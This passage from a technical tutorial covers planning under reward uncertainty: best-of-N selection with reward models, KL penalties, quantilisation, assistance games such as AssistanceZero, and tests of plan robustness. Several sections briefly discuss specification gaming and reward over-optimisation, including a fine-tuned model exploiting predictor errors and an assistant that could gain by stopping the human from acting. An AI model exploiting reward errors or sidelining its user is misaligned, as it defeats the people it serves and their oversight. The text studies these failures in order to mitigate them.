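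They tested the method on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, with $N$ up to 512. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the highest accuracy across all tested values of $N$, then the accuracy at $N = 512$.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
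| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty reduced over-optimisation on all three benchmarks. On the two that the predictor had not trained on, ignoring the reward model and selecting the most typical answer worked best, which suggests that the reward model was unreliable on them. The choice of features also matters. When the predictor learned the outputs of a random network instead, accuracy on GSM8K at $N = 512$ never exceeded 74.9%.

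The method assumes that the reward model is reliable on typical answers. If it overrates a mistake that the language model often makes, the penalty won't correct the score, because the answer looks familiar. The results also cover only choosing among answers from a fixed language model. During fine-tuning, the model could also learn to write answers that exploit errors in the predictor.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

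Sampled reward functions can all miss the same danger, and so can the members of an ensemble. Staying close to a policy that people already trust, such as a demonstrator's, can protect against some of these shared errors. This relies on the trusted policy rarely doing harm, but nobody needs to specify exactly what that harm would be.

The KL penalty in fine-tuning is one way to do this. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the trusted model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the trusted model gives an ordinary answer with probability 0.999 and a harmful answer with probability 0.001, and the reward model mistakenly scores the harmful one 10 points higher. The new probability of the harmful answer is 96% at $\beta = 1$, 13% at $\beta = 2$ and 0.7% at $\beta = 5$. With a 30-point error, the probability is 29% even at $\beta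 = 5$. The penalty therefore protects against harm only if the reward model's errors are small enough relative to $\beta$.

Best-of-N also stays fairly close to the trusted model when $N$ is small. If the harmful answer always gets the highest score, the system selects it whenever it appears. It appears 1% of the time with 10 answers and 40% with 512, which helps explain why accuracy can first rise and then fall as $N$ grows.

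Staying close to the trusted policy limits how much a planner can improve on it, and a planner that simply copies the policy can't improve on it at all. Yu and colleagues argue that keeping the whole distribution of selected answers close to the original model's is too conservative, because it treats unusually good answers like any other unusual answers.

PG-BROIL can stay close more selectively by measuring each return relative to the demonstrator's, as BROIL can. If rewards are weighted sums of features, this difference is

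$$w \cdot (\phi_\pi - \phi_E)$$

where $w$ lists the weights and $\phi_\pi$ and $\phi_E$ are the average feature counts of the policy and the demonstrator. If both cross gravel equally often, uncertainty about gravel cancels. A robot that is sure rubbish is worth collecting but unsure about gravel can collect more rubbish than the demonstrator while crossing the same amount of gravel. This assumes that the features capture everything that matters and that the demonstrator's use of gravel was acceptable.

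### Quantilisation

Quantilisation caps how much more often a planner takes any action than the trusted policy does. The planner ranks the trusted policy's actions by expected return and picks one at random from the best fraction $q$, in proportion to the trusted policy's probabilities. At $q = 1$ it imitates the trusted policy, and as $q$ approaches 0 it takes the best action the trusted policy might take.

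No action's probability can rise by a factor of more than $1/q$. If hidden damage is never negative, its expected value can't rise by more than that factor either. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, credits this bound to Jessica Taylor. Suppose one in 10,000 human actions does 1,000 units of damage, for an expected damage of 0.1. A planner that picks from the best 10% then has an expected damage of at most 1, whereas one that always takes the highest-scoring action could do the full 1,000.

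For a language model, quantilisation takes no more computation than best-of-N. The system can write 512 answers, keep the 51 with the highest scores, and pick one at random. In the example above, this lowers the probability of the harmful answer from 40% to about 1%. The average quality may also be lower, because the system no longer always picks the highest-scoring answer.

The bound fails if the trusted policy also has large hidden benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, separates the written reward from an unknown hidden reward and assumes that demonstrations do acceptably on the hidden part on average. Suppose the 10% of actions with the highest written reward have a hidden reward of −100, and the other 90% have +11.1. The demonstrator's average hidden reward is about 0, but a planner that picks only from the first group always gets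 −100. If the hidden reward has no limit in either direction, only imitating the demonstrator exactly has a guarantee. If hidden costs are limited but hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitating the demonstrator or maximising the written reward, not from quantilisation.

Carey tested quantilisation on three simulated tasks where the written reward was misleading. In all three, agents that maximised the written reward did badly on the true one, and quantilisers did better. A quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ did much better than plain imitation at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on a driving task and a pinball game. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee. The quantilisers only approximated quantilisation because they had to learn their policies from a limited number of demonstrations.

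Someone also has to choose the trusted distribution and $q$. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that lowering $q$ may seem to improve performance until the system suddenly fails. If every high-scoring action is harmful, choosing randomly among them doesn't help. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives an example in which many high-scoring policies collect their reward from the same faulty state. Its remedy is to choose among policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states, so that one fault can't affect them all.

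Long plans need extra care because the factor of $1/q$ can apply again at every step. Suppose an accident takes five actions in a row, and the trusted policy takes each with probability 0.1, so it causes the accident one time in 100,000. If those actions always rank in the best 10%, a planner that quantilises each step separately with $q = 0.1$ causes the accident every time. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for flat MDPs that assumes costs are independent, but the algorithm still requires listing the states.

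In a large problem without chance events, the planner can draw 1,000 complete plans from the trusted policy and choose at random from the best 100. The factor of 10 then applies once, to the cost of the whole plan. This works only if the trusted policy produces good plans often enough. If a plan needs 20 correct choices and the trusted policy gets each right half the time, only about one plan in a million is entirely right, so 1,000 draws will almost certainly not include one.

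The planner can rank these plans by their CVaR over the reward posterior instead of by a single score. It then avoids dangers that some of the sampled reward functions penalize, and the factor of 10 still limits any harm that none of them penalize.

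## Planning while the reward can still be learned

The cautious plans so far assume that the agent learns nothing more about its reward before it acts. If it can ask someone, or watch what they do, caution may be an expensive way to handle the uncertainty. In the route example, a robot that learned the true hypothesis before setting out would take the best route for that hypothesis. Its average return would be

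$$0.1 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 6 + 0.7 \times 10 = 9.2$$

Without the answer, the best average return is 8.2, so the answer raises the average by 1.0, and the robot should ask if asking lowers its return by less than that. The maximin mixture has an average return of 8.125 and guarantees at least 3.75. With the answer, the robot's lowest return is 6, so asking improves both the average and the worst case.

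### What a question is worth

The robot needs to ask only one of the two questions. If it asks whether X is harmful, it can take Route B after a yes and Route A after a no, and its average return is still 9.2. Asking only about Y also gives 9.2, so learning the second answer would not raise the average return.

A question is worth less when the answer may be wrong. If the answer about X is right 90% of the time, the average return is 8.98, so the question is worth 0.78. Watching a person can be almost as good as asking. If the robot sees a person choose a route once, and the person follows the Boltzmann likelihood with $\beta = 1$, the robot's average return is just under 9.2.

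A robot that recomputes its maximin plan after an imperfect answer gains nothing. The answer makes some hypotheses less probable but rules none out, and maximin doesn't use probabilities, so the robot chooses the same mixture as before. It does better if it decides in advance how to respond to each answer. Taking B after a yes and A after a no gives expected returns of 9 under H1, 5.4 under H2 and 10 under H3, which raises the worst-case expected return from 3.75 to 5.4. The robot therefore has to apply maximin to the whole plan, including the questions.

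Caution can also stop a robot from learning, because a robot that always avoids X never finds out from experience that X is harmless. If it makes the same trip 100 times, it loses reward to the detour each time, while a single answer at the start would be worth 1.0 on every trip.

### The belief becomes part of the state

An agent that can learn has to plan for what it may believe later. Suppose a person follows a fixed policy that depends on their reward function. Each time the agent sees them act, it updates its belief about that function as it would after a demonstration. The agent's best action depends on both the state and this belief, so a planner has to find a good action for every combination of the two that might arise. If the agent rounds probabilities to whole percentages, there are 5,151 possible beliefs over three reward functions and about 4.3 × 10¹² over ten, and each can occur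 in every state of the original problem.

An agent that plans while it can still learn the reward faces a POMDP, and POMDPs are intractable in general. Here the agent sees everything except the person's goal, which never changes. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) call this a hidden-goal MDP in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* and prove that the restriction doesn't help in the worst case. Finite-horizon planning is still PSPACE-complete, even if actions have no random effects.

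The proof uses logical formulas in which two sides take turns setting the variables. Suppose the formula is "($x_1$ or $x_2$) and (not $x_1$ or not $x_2$)". The person wants a particular clause to be true, but the assistant doesn't know which one. The person sets $x_1$ at random, the assistant sets $x_2$, and the assistant earns 1 if the person's chosen clause is true. The assistant can always succeed here by setting $x_2$ to the opposite of $x_1$, which makes both clauses true. For longer formulas, deciding whether the assistant can always succeed is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

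In this construction, the person's actions reveal nothing about the goal. Fern and colleagues therefore study a more favourable case in which the person can do well alone, accepts help only if it suits the goal, and loses nothing when the assistant offers the wrong help. The assistant earns a bonus of 1 for each accepted offer.

In that case, a simple assistant that always makes the offer most likely to be accepted does nearly as well as one that knows the goal. The number of bonuses it misses on average is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, which measures uncertainty in bits. If the user is equally likely to want any of 1,000 folders, the assistant misses at most about 10 bonuses on average, however long the task. The loss is small because each time the user declines an offer and does something else, the assistant can rule out goals that together held at least half of the remaining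 probability.

### Assistance games

People may behave differently when they know that a robot is learning from them. An assistance game models this by treating the person as a second player. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by

- a set of states, and a set of actions for each player
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ that depend on the human's action $a^H$ and the robot's action $a^R$
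- a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters $\theta$ and a shared reward function $r(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$
- a probability distribution over the starting state and $\theta$, and a discount factor.

Only the human sees $\theta$ at the start. The human and the robot both see the state and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward. The human therefore has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although the reward function has no term for teaching or learning.

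In one of the paper's examples, a person wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.52$. A person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer only that $\theta$ is above 0.5 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04, but a robot that takes this to mean they value both about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50. Good demonstrations can therefore differ from the best way to do the task alone.

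Games with several players who see different things can be far harder to solve than POMDPs. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues prove in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that cooperative planning for two or more such players is NEXP-complete when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. It provably differs from P, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve this planning problem in general.

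The proof uses a grid that the players have to cover with tiles, following rules about which tiles can be neighbours. Each player learns one random location and names a tile for it, without knowing the other's location. To be sure their answers are compatible, the players must have agreed on a tiling of the whole grid, which can have exponentially many squares.

Assistance games avoid this because the only private information is $\theta$, which the human learns once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees what both players see. At each step, the coordinator chooses the robot's action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to each possible $\theta$. This turns the game into a single-agent POMDP with only $|S| \times |\Theta|$ hidden states. The robot can act optimally by tracking only the current state and the belief about $\theta$. This approach assumes that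 the human and the robot agree on their policies in advance, which real users and robots may not do.

The coordinator still has too many options. If the human has 10 actions and there are 20 possible values of $\theta$, there are 10²⁰ rules to consider at each step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a planner doesn't have to try them all. Once it fixes how the robot will respond to each human action, it can compute the human's best action separately for each $\theta$. That takes 20 × 10 comparisons instead of 10²⁰. The planner can also replace the best action with a Boltzmann choice to model a person who makes mistakes.

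The test was a cooking game in which a robot doesn't know which recipe the human wants. With two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. The new method removes the exponential number of rules, but what remains is a POMDP.

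The solutions included humans teaching the robot what they wanted. In a game with a sandwich and a tomato soup, a human who wants soup starts with the tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich waits, because any ingredient might mislead the robot. The human and robot always made the right recipe, while a robot that assumed the human was cooking alone failed up to half the time. But in simulations with four recipes, the success rate fell from above 90% with humans who taught to about 70% with rational humans who didn't, and to about 40% with humans who neither taught nor acted rationally.

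### AssistanceZero

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰, in which a human and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each location contains air or one of nine other block types. There are more than 20,000 possible actions, though only a few are usually valid at any moment. The human sees a transparent blueprint of the house, but the assistant sees only the human's actions.

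Each correct placement or removal of a block gives a reward of 1, and each wrong one usually gives a reward of −1. (The paper's formula has the opposite sign, but its text makes clear that this is what was meant.) The houses came from a dataset of buildings made by people, and the researchers tested the assistants on houses not used in training.

They first used a fixed model of the human that imitated recordings of real players, which made the assistant's problem a POMDP. They then tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular policy gradient method. An assistant trained with PPO had no trouble building a house when it was given the goal, but it learned to do almost nothing when it wasn't.

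If a correct action has a reward of 1 and a wrong one has a reward of −1, acting is worthwhile only if the assistant is right more than half the time. An untrained assistant isn't, so it first learns to leave the blocks alone and then gets little practice at guessing the goal. The reward is also noisy, because it includes the results of the human's actions and because a sensible guess by the assistant can still turn out wrong.

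The researchers made PPO slightly more useful by rewarding the assistant only for its own actions and adding a training signal for placing the right kind of block. But this changed the game, and the researchers point out that such an assistant could gain by preventing the human from acting so that it could do the work itself.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero with a neural network that reads the history of the game and has four outputs, or heads:

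| Head | Output | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A probability for each assistant action | The actions that the search selected |
| Value | The expected future reward | The rewards that followed |
| Reward | A probability for each block type at each location of the finished house | The true blueprint, which is available during training |
| Human action | A probability for each human action | What the simulated human did |

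An ordinary tree search needs to know the reward and the next state, and in this game both depend on the hidden blueprint. AssistanceZero uses predictions instead. Each simulated trajectory works as follows:

1. Choose an assistant action with AlphaZero's selection formula.
2. Draw a human action from the predicted probabilities, and compute the next state from the rules of the game.
3. Estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted goals:

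$$\hat r(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_\theta r(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\, \hat p(\theta \mid h')$$

4. Repeat until the trajectory reaches a new node, then use the value head there and update the averages along the path.

Here $h$ is the history so far and $h'$ is the history after the two actions. If the network gives a 70% chance that a location should contain wood and a 30% chance that it should be empty, placing wood there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Because $h'$ includes the simulated human action, the predicted goal changes as the search looks ahead, so the search can account for what the assistant would learn from the human's next moves.

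The network's memory replaces an exact belief over 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, which nobody could compute. In a separate test without that memory, the assistant contributed nothing.

### What AssistanceZero achieved

The main comparison used 1,000 games with the simulated human:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
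| PPO, original reward | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| PPO, altered reward and extra training signal | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero performed just as well with its policy head alone as it did with search. The search therefore helped during training, by giving the policy better actions to imitate, but made no difference afterwards.

The researchers then looked for a more realistic human model. Models that tried to maximise reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly, and assistants trained with them were the least helpful. Models that only imitated people predicted well but built too slowly. The best assistants were trained with human models that combined imitation with tree search. With these models, AssistanceZero reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. Another assistant, which resembled a language model after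 supervised fine-tuning, first learned to predict a simulated human's actions and then to imitate an expert assistant. It reduced the human's actions only to 241.

Sixteen people also took part in a study. After a practice round, each built the same house alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert who couldn't see the blueprint. The order varied between participants. They rated helpfulness from 1 to 5:

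| Assistant | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned assistant | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

People needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, when the assistant had built the walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

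These results are good evidence against the claim that assistance games can't be scaled beyond toy problems. They don't contradict the worst-case hardness results, because real houses have walls, floors and roofs, so a few actions reveal a lot about the goal. The comparison with fine-tuning is weaker evidence, because the fine-tuned assistant had only nine recorded games with an expert to imitate. The researchers also did not test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they found hard to apply to this game.

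AssistanceZero also maximises expected return, with no aversion to risk. It will place a block that has a 60% chance of being right, because the expected reward is 0.2. This is reasonable in Minecraft, where someone can undo most mistakes with one more action. Under the same rule, the robot in the route example would cross X if it could not ask first.

A cautious assistant would need a different reward head as well as a new objective. The current head predicts each location separately, which is enough for expected return because the rewards are added together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a wall should be one row higher, and the row has ten blocks. If the assistant builds the row, all ten blocks are right or all ten are wrong, so the average over the worst 10% of cases is −10. A planner that treated the ten predictions as independent would estimate −5.3. The new head would need to predict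 whole houses, or at least which blocks belong together.

The assistant also depends on its human model, which the researchers built from 18 games with five players. Someone who builds in an unusual way might confuse an assistant trained with it. AssistanceZero finds a good response to this fixed model instead of solving the joint game, and no theorem bounds how far its policy is from the best one. The assistant can't ask questions in Minecraft, so the experiment tests learning by watching. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar game, where the actions are messages and the assistant would have a reason to ask for clarification, but they have not tested this.

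### A guarantee for repeated one-step games

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound for a simpler assistance game with many rounds of one step each. In each round, the human sees their current preference and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The preference can change between rounds, but earlier actions don't affect it.

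Even in one round, with 20 preferences and 10 actions for each player, the human has 10²⁰ possible policies and the assistant has 10¹⁰. But the assistant's policy works like a menu that lists one response for each human action, and the human picks the best item for their current preference. Adding an item helps less if the menu already has good ones, so the problem is submodular.

Known methods for submodular problems can then guarantee at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible reward. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms for the human and the assistant whose average reward approaches at least this fraction of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. If that pair would earn 0.9 per round, their guaranteed average approaches about 0.57. They also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless every problem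 in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

The shortfall per round shrinks slowly. Ignoring logarithms, halving it takes 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the players agree on a shared code in advance. The guarantee allows the assistant to use any of a broad class of learning methods, but it requires the human to follow a particular algorithm, which changes policy only rarely so that the assistant can keep up. Few people would choose their actions by running an optimisation program. The guarantee also doesn't apply to long tasks such as building a house, because each round stands alone.

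### Asking a designer about many maps at once

A robot can also question its designer before or between tasks. In each query of Liampas's batch method, the designer picks the best of several reward functions for each map in a batch the robot has encountered in use. An earlier method used only a single training map. Since different maps contain different terrain, each answer in the batch method can reveal something new.

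The program chooses the query with the largest expected reduction in posterior entropy. This measure is convenient, but it isn't the same as the value of the answer. In the route example, asking about Y reduces the entropy by 0.72 bits and asking about X by 0.47 bits, yet both answers are worth 1.0. An answer that affects no decision is worth nothing, even if it reduces the entropy by a whole bit.

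While the posterior is still uncertain, the robot plans cautiously, using either the step-wise rule or a penalty for variance. After each batch, the program updates the posterior and the robot plans again.

Liampas tested the method on 12-by-12 gridworlds. The single-map method came close to the best return after about 50 queries but never fully identified the reward function. The batch method identified it after six queries with five maps per batch, and after one query with ten maps. Six queries on five maps require 30 answers, so batching reduces the designer's work less than the query counts suggest. When each new batch introduced unfamiliar terrain features, the method needed about 40 answers.

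The cautious planner roughly halved the variance of the return when the new features first appeared, but it also gave up a lot of reward. Sometimes it stayed near the start and ignored the goal. The loss of reward disappeared once the answers had made the posterior nearly certain.

However, a program that knew the true reward function gave all the answers. A real designer would have to judge the robot's behaviour on each map and might miss a problem that the program would detect. Liampas also tried to reduce the number of answers by asking for one overall choice per batch, but then the posterior never converged to a single reward function. The best candidate on one map could be the worst on another, so a single choice gave too little information about the reward function.

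## Testing whether the plan is robust

A reported worst-case return of 3.75 can mislead a reviewer in three ways, each of which needs its own test. The plan may do worse under a reward function that the planner never tried, a much better plan may exist, or the plan may be safe only because it achieves almost nothing.

### Check the certificate

A certificate lets a reviewer confirm that no better plan exists without repeating the search. For maximin, it is the list of weights $w_i$ on the reward functions that the solver reports with its plan. As in the section on linear programming, the best return under the averaged reward limits what any plan can guarantee:

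$$\max_\pi \min_i J_i(\pi) \;\le\; \max_\pi \sum_i w_i J_i(\pi)$$

Any nonnegative weights that sum to 1 give a valid upper limit on what a plan can guarantee, though some limits are loose. With equal weights in the route example, Route B has the highest average, 6.67, so no plan can guarantee more than that. The solver's weights, 0.375 on H1 and 0.625 on H2, lower the limit to 3.75. A plan that guaranteed 3.5 would therefore be within 0.25 of the optimum. The same test works for CVaR if no weight exceeds its hypothesis's probability divided by the chosen fraction.

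Grand-Clément proves that when the set of reward functions is convex and compact, a single function in it can serve as the certificate, because the best possible return under that function equals the maximin value.

However, the limit is valid only if the planner finds the best return under the averaged reward. Suppose it never finds Route A:

| | Planner finds all three routes | Planner misses Route A |
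|---|---|---|
| Best worst-case return | 3.75 | 3 |
| Limit from the certificate | 3.75 | 3 |
| Largest regret of Route B | 6 | 3 |
| Minimax regret | 3.75 | 2.1 |

Without Route A, the planner chooses Route C, which returns 3. Its certificate puts all the weight on H2, where the best return the planner can find is also 3. The matching values make the plan look optimal, but the true optimum is 3.75, so the weak planner has produced both a suboptimal plan and an invalid proof that the plan is optimal.

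The mistake is more dangerous for regret. Route C does guarantee a return of 3, even though a better plan exists, but the planner's regret figures are wrong because it underestimates the best return under H2. To minimise regret, it would take Route B with probability 0.7 and Route C otherwise, and it would report a largest regret of 2.1 when the true figure is 5.1.

A reviewer can look for such mistakes by scoring policies from other sources, such as a person's suggestion or a different planner's output. Suppose someone suggests Route A, which has a return of 6 under H2, while the best policy the planner found has a return of 3. Route A's regret would then be −3. Regret can't be negative, so the planner must have missed a better policy. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes a similar sign in games, where a negative estimate of how far players are from equilibrium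 means that the search for their best responses failed.

In a flat MDP, a reviewer can bound the optimal value without relying on the planner. If a sweep of Bellman backups raises none of the values in a table, every entry is at least the optimal value for its state, no matter where the table came from. In a larger problem, the reviewer can solve an easier version that gives the robot extra abilities. For example, a robot that can pass through walls can do at least as well as one that can't, so its best return is an upper bound on the original robot's, though often a loose one.

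### An experiment with understated regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which poor estimates of the best return undid a robustness result. The reward function was known, and the uncertainty was about which maze the agent would face.

In one game, Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was sensible. A few had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that kept collecting keys would waste time. The final test used only mazes of the rare type. Ordinary training on random mazes does little to correct the habit of collecting too many keys, because an agent that fails in 1% of mazes loses at most 1% of the maximum return on average.

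The experiments compared random mazes with methods that select mazes where the agent's regret seems high. The most flexible method, ACCEL, also edits those mazes to make similar ones. Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible return in each maze. One version of ACCEL computed it exactly with a graph algorithm, while another used the highest return the agent had achieved in that maze.

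With exact values, ACCEL produced robust agents in all three games, even when only one training maze in 100,000 was of the rare type. With estimated values, it did worse in Keys and Chests than training on random mazes. Chests are scarce in the rare mazes, so the agent is unlikely to get a high return there by chance. If it has never opened more than one of three chests, for example, the best possible result is estimated to be one chest. The agent's regret then appears to be zero, so ACCEL doesn't prioritize that maze. A less flexible method that replayed mazes without editing them was less affected by the bad estimates.

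The estimates were sometimes good enough. In a game about finding cheese, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of the mazes were of the rare type, while training on random mazes needed about 10%. The researchers also prove that an agent within $\epsilon$ of the minimax regret loses at most $\epsilon$ on any mix of mazes. If the search for high-regret mazes falls short, this bound worsens in proportion.

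### Search for the worst reward in several ways

For a fixed policy in a flat MDP, a linear program can find the worst reward function in a polytope. But if the reward functions are neural networks, or if the criterion is regret, the reviewer may have to rely on an incomplete search. Such a search can miss the worst case, so it may make the plan look more robust than it is, but never less robust.

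Games researchers have measured how much such searches miss. They call the amount that a policy loses to its worst possible opponent its exploitability. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained an opponent to beat a fixed policy, using tree search and a neural network. They compared it with local best response, an older method that looks only a short way ahead and then applies a rule of thumb from poker. The test used a simplified form of two-player Texas hold'em and three crude policies whose exploitability they could calculate exactly:

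| Policy under attack | Share found by trained opponent | Share found by local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Plays at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Each method missed about a third of one policy's exploitability, but the other method found nearly all of it. Local best response uses a rule of thumb that assumes the other player always calls, so it is perfectly suited to the policy that does. Beating the random player requires looking several steps ahead, which local best response doesn't do. Taking the higher of the two results would have found at least 98.9% of the exploitability in every case. A reviewer should therefore use searches that work differently from each other, and first try them on a plan with a known weakness.

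A search for weaknesses may find none because the search itself failed. In chess, the trained opponent beat an early version of an AlphaZero agent but not later versions. The researchers think the opponent never won its first games against the later versions, so it had nothing to learn from. The agent was still far from perfect, since it could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5.

Some searches also can't reach the dangerous cases. ACCEL's usual edits never turned a common maze into a rare one, so it couldn't find rare mazes if the training set contained none. With edits that could create rare mazes, ACCEL could produce robust agents even from a training set without them.

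A stronger search for weaknesses can change how policies compare. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) tested agents for the board game Diplomacy. When the attacker had only a small search budget, two agents trained by reinforcement learning looked less exploitable than one that imitated people. The comparison was less clear against the best attackers the researchers found.

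A person also needs to review the worst case that a search finds. Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that beat AlphaZero at Go by exploiting the way computer programs score unfinished positions. Human players would have removed the dead stones and awarded AlphaZero the win. Similarly, the worst reward function for a plan may be one that nobody would consider plausible. The reviewer should then question the set of reward functions as well as the plan.

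### Use fresh samples and different starting points

A plan's score on the posterior samples used to choose it is usually too high. Suppose a robot has 20 routes, each crossing a different kind of unfamiliar ground. Each kind of ground independently has a 0.1 probability of being harmful. A route returns 0 if its ground is harmful and 10 otherwise, so every route has a CVaR of 0 for the worst 10%.

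With 20 posterior samples, a route chosen in advance has a 12% chance of looking safe in all of them. But the planner searches for a route that looks safe, and there is a 93% chance that at least one of the 20 does. It will then report a CVaR of 10 for a route that is no safer than the rest. In general, if $\hat F(\pi)$ is a policy's score on a random sample, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_\pi \hat F(\pi)\big] \;\ge\; \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\hat F(\pi)\big]$$

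because the planner tends to select policies that were lucky in that sample.

A reviewer can correct this by scoring the finished plan on new samples. In the example, 20 new samples have an 88% chance of including at least one in which the chosen ground is harmful, and 50 have a 99.5% chance. If the planner then revises the plan using those samples, the reviewer needs another set.

CVaR has a second source of optimism, because the formula also chooses the threshold $\sigma$ that gives the highest score on the sample. To avoid this, the reviewer can keep the threshold from the planning samples and average

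$$\sigma - \frac{1}{q}\max(0,\ \sigma - J_i)$$

over the new ones. On average, the result can't exceed the true CVaR. In the example, $\sigma = 10$ gives 10 for each sample in which the ground is safe and −90 for each in which it is harmful. The expected score is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, which is the correct value.

The new samples should come from a separate sampler run with a different starting point, because a single run may stay near one group of reward functions. Testing the plan on these samples still can't reveal errors in the posterior, such as distortions caused by the planner used during inference.

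Policy searches also need different starting points. In the earlier corridor example, local search found the better policy only if it started with a probability of walking forward above 0.72. If ten restarts draw that probability uniformly between 0 and 1, there is about a 4% chance that all of them miss the better policy. But newly initialized neural networks often give all actions similar probabilities. With two actions, every restart would then begin near 0.5 and end at the same poor policy, so their agreement would not be evidence that the policy is good.

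### Double the budget

Another test is to double the planner's search budget and see whether the policy, its worst-case return or the reward function that produces that return changes. The reviewer should use the same evaluation samples both times, so that sampling noise doesn't look like an effect of the budget. Any important change shows that the original budget was too small.

The reviewer should double the attack budget, which is spent finding the worst reward, separately from the planning budget. More planning may produce a better plan, while a larger attack budget may reveal that the existing plan is worse than it seemed. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* warns that comparisons between solutions are useful only if the attacks on them use the same computational resources. It describes a solution that survives these attacks as "robust up to our computational resources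 to attack it".

Timbers and colleagues' Go experiment shows why a fixed attack budget can mislead. The more AlphaZero searched before each move, the longer the opponent took to find an effective exploit, but the opponent found one at every search setting. A reviewer who had stopped the attack early might have concluded that more search made AlphaZero robust.

The same ambiguity affects *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which tested a Liar's Poker agent called Solly. In three-player games, a trained opponent earned about 1.0 units per round against an early version of Solly but only about 0.25 against more advanced ones. Solly had probably become harder to exploit, but the results would look similar if its weaknesses had only become harder to find. The paper therefore treats the opponent's score as a lower bound on what a better opponent could earn.

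More planning can also make a plan worse by exploiting errors in the reward. In Yu and colleagues' best-of-N experiment, accuracy eventually fell as the system chose from more answers, although having more answers can only raise the chosen answer's score from the reward model. The reviewer should therefore evaluate the larger-budget plan with a measure the planner did not use.

If doubling the search budget doesn't change the plan, that is only weak evidence that the plan is good. UCT needs at least 8 × 10¹³ trajectories to find the best path in the 16-step chain from the section on approximate planners. Starting from 1,000 trajectories, it would still miss that path after 36 doublings.

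### Compare with exact solutions on smaller problems

A reviewer can check an approximate planner by shrinking the problem until an exact planner can solve it, then running both planners on the smaller version. When this is possible, the exact check often takes little computation. In Leduc poker, a very small card game, Timbers and colleagues calculated an exact best response in 30 microseconds, while training an opponent took 150 seconds.

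If the approximate planner fails on the small problem, the reviewer has a clear reason to distrust it on the large one. Success on the small problem is harder to interpret. The trained opponent found between 86% and 99.6% of the exploitability in Leduc poker and another small game, but in the larger game it found only 69% for the policy that always calls.

The small test should use the same approximations as the full problem. Against random play in Leduc poker, the opponent found 99.6% of the exploitability when it stored its estimates in a table, but only 86% with a neural network. The test should also keep whatever makes the full problem difficult. A three-step version of the chain would not show the trouble UCT has with 16 steps.

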